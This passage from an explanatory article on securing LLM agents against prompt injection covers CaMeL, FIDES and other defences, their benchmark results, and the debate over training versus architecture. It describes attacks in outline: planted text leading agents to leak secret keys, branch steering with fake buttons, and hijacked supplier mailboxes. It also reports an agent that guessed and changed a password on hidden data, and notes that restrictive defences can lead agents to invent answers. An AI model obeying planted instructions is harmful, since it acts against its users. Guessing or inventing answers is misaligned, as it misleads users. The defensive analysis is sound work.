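| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
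|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
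| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles variables | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data, as in CaMeL | Put a false value in a variable, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message after the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the final answer directly |

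"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" illustrates the map-reduce pattern with an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into answering yes, but could also have had a file included by writing a real invoice.

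Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten case studies, including a booking assistant and a résumé screener, but did not report AgentDojo results for them. Each pattern deliberately limits the range of tasks an agent can do. For example, a customer service agent that can only pick from three actions is safe from commands planted in the results of those actions, but it cannot handle requests that require any other action.

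### Successors and a first deployment

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that assign work to other agents. Its main principle is that passing information between agents must not raise its trust level. The design preserves the planned sequence of steps when each agent has a single parent that calls it, but does not yet cover agents that exchange messages freely.

*CapLite* (2026) is a defence for small models, which it tested alongside others on 15 models. The table gives the number of successful attacks, the share of tasks completed under attack, and the number of tokens used relative to CapLite:

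| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 1.0 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About the same | 5.5 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 1.6 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 3.5 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 3.7 |

CaMeL failed to stop 20 of 13,935 attacks, or about one in 700. These failures do not necessarily contradict its guarantee, which covers only what the policy forbids. In the table, the defences that completed more tasks also let more attacks through.

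Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature. The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. Text planted in a report might lead the model to read a file of secret keys. FIDES labels that file as private, so it blocks the model from posting a public comment after reading it. The agent also cannot change files once untrusted text is in the conversation. Developers can have FIDES ask a person to approve blocked actions.

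If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted. This default is risky and reverses the old principle of fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

### Mixed authors and stolen accounts

A trust label is only as reliable as the information about who could write to the source, and many sources have several authors. For example, an email from a known supplier may quote a message from somebody else. If the software can separate the parts, as it can with the fields of an email record, it can label each one. Otherwise, the whole text should get the trust level of its least trusted author.

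The user's own message can also contain text written by other people. Willison's design treats everything in the message as trustworthy, and FIDES does the same with user messages and tool descriptions. A pasted email would therefore get the same trust level as the user, and a malicious tool supplier's description would count as trusted. The application could reduce the problem by giving users a separate place to attach other people's text.

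An authenticated address shows which account sent an email, but not who was using it. If a thief takes over a registered supplier's mailbox, the thief's emails will have level 1. Under the invoice policy, the thief could get the company to pay a false bill of up to £500 once a month, but the money would go to the real supplier because changing the bank account would still require a phone call. If the company had let any message from a registered address change the register, one stolen password would be enough to redirect every payment.

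### Labels that spread

The low-water mark has an older counterpart for secrecy, the high-water mark, which Clark Weissman introduced in 1969. It raises a file to the highest secrecy level of any file open at the time. If somebody consults an unclassified dictionary while writing a top secret report, the dictionary becomes top secret. Over time, most files end up at the highest level. Integrity labels tend to fall towards the lowest level in the same way. For example, in Microsoft's framework, once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

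Hiding text in variables and labelling fields separately both slow this drift. Costa and colleagues also discuss a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can have a higher trust level because it never depended on the other messages. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that tracking variables or running a model several times adds substantial delay. It calls for principled rules on when software may safely relax a label.

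Agents may also guess when they cannot see what they need. In one FIDES test, the user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden, so the agent judged it suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The guess broke no rule and counted as a success. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares its own defence with a modified FIDES, argues that an overly restrictive defence replaces unsafe actions with failed tasks and invented answers.

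### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Some tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. Costa and colleagues put about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this group, but 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocked most of these, as its designers intended.

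The user may have had good reason to delegate to the file, but an integrity label does not record delegation. The user could read the file and then endorse it, which takes time. Or the quarantined model could choose from a short list of actions the user has approved, such as paying a registered supplier or filing the document. The file could then affect which action the model chooses but could not add a new one.

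An attacker can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Such an agent cannot predict what will be on the screen, so its plan includes alternative branches. An attacker cannot add a branch, but a fake button can mislead the agent about which one to take. The paper calls this branch steering and adds redundant checks to reduce it. A false price could similarly mislead a shopping agent that may buy an item under £50, even though its user approved every step of the plan.

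### Who writes the policy

Someone has to choose the trust levels, decide which tools need checks and define the exceptions. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain its policies. Willison doubts that most people can, since he finds the permission settings of cloud services hard to understand even after working on application security for two decades.

Researchers have to do this work too. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) includes a comparison with Progent that required policies for seven kinds of agent. Progent came with policies for four, so the researchers wrote the other three by hand. A policy also has to change when a company adds a tool or lets a new group of employees edit the supplier register.

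Asking users to approve exceptions gives them part of the work, and they may start to approve everything, as Willison warned in 2023. Under the invoice policy, users are asked only about unusual amounts, and finance staff handle new account numbers. A company could start by having its security staff write policies for a few dangerous tools, such as payments, outgoing email and file deletion. Many smaller mistakes would still be possible, but these policies would be much easier to maintain than a policy for everything.

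### Training or architecture

People who expect better training to be enough can point to rapid progress. GPT-5-Mini's resistance to human attackers has improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the instructions planted in LivePI's emails, files and tutorials. Companies also let employees make payments without proof that nobody could deceive them. If models became as hard to deceive as a careful employee, many companies might accept the remaining risk.

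Unlike labels, a well-trained model can also detect that an email makes no sense, or complete a to-do list but skip the one item that a stranger planted. A strict policy might block the whole list. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only the agent's text, such as planted instructions that produce an empty summary. A policy on payments would not stop these attacks, so the quality of the summary depends on the model.

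Those who favour architectural defences doubt that training can ever provide a guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They note that researchers have worked for more than a decade on images altered to fool computer vision without solving the problem. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Microsoft advises developers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake could trigger any action the agent can take for its user.

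David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects developers to contain the weakness but perhaps never remove it. He recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures can reveal them. He suggests that a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The disagreement matters most when a single success is valuable. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, gains the attacker $G$ and costs $c$ to attempt, it is profitable on average when

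$$pG > c.$$

If a fraudulent payment would gain an attacker £10,000 and an email costs a penny to send, training alone would have to bring the success rate below one in a million to make the attack unprofitable. Comparing the model to a careful employee also understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a text that deceives a model can use it on every company that runs that model.

Architecture reduces $G$ instead. If the payment tool accepts only accounts from the register, a stranger who deceives the model every time still cannot redirect the money. But this restriction does not stop a planted line from making the assistant omit a supplier's complaint from a summary. For that kind of attack, $p$ still depends on how well the model has learned to resist it.
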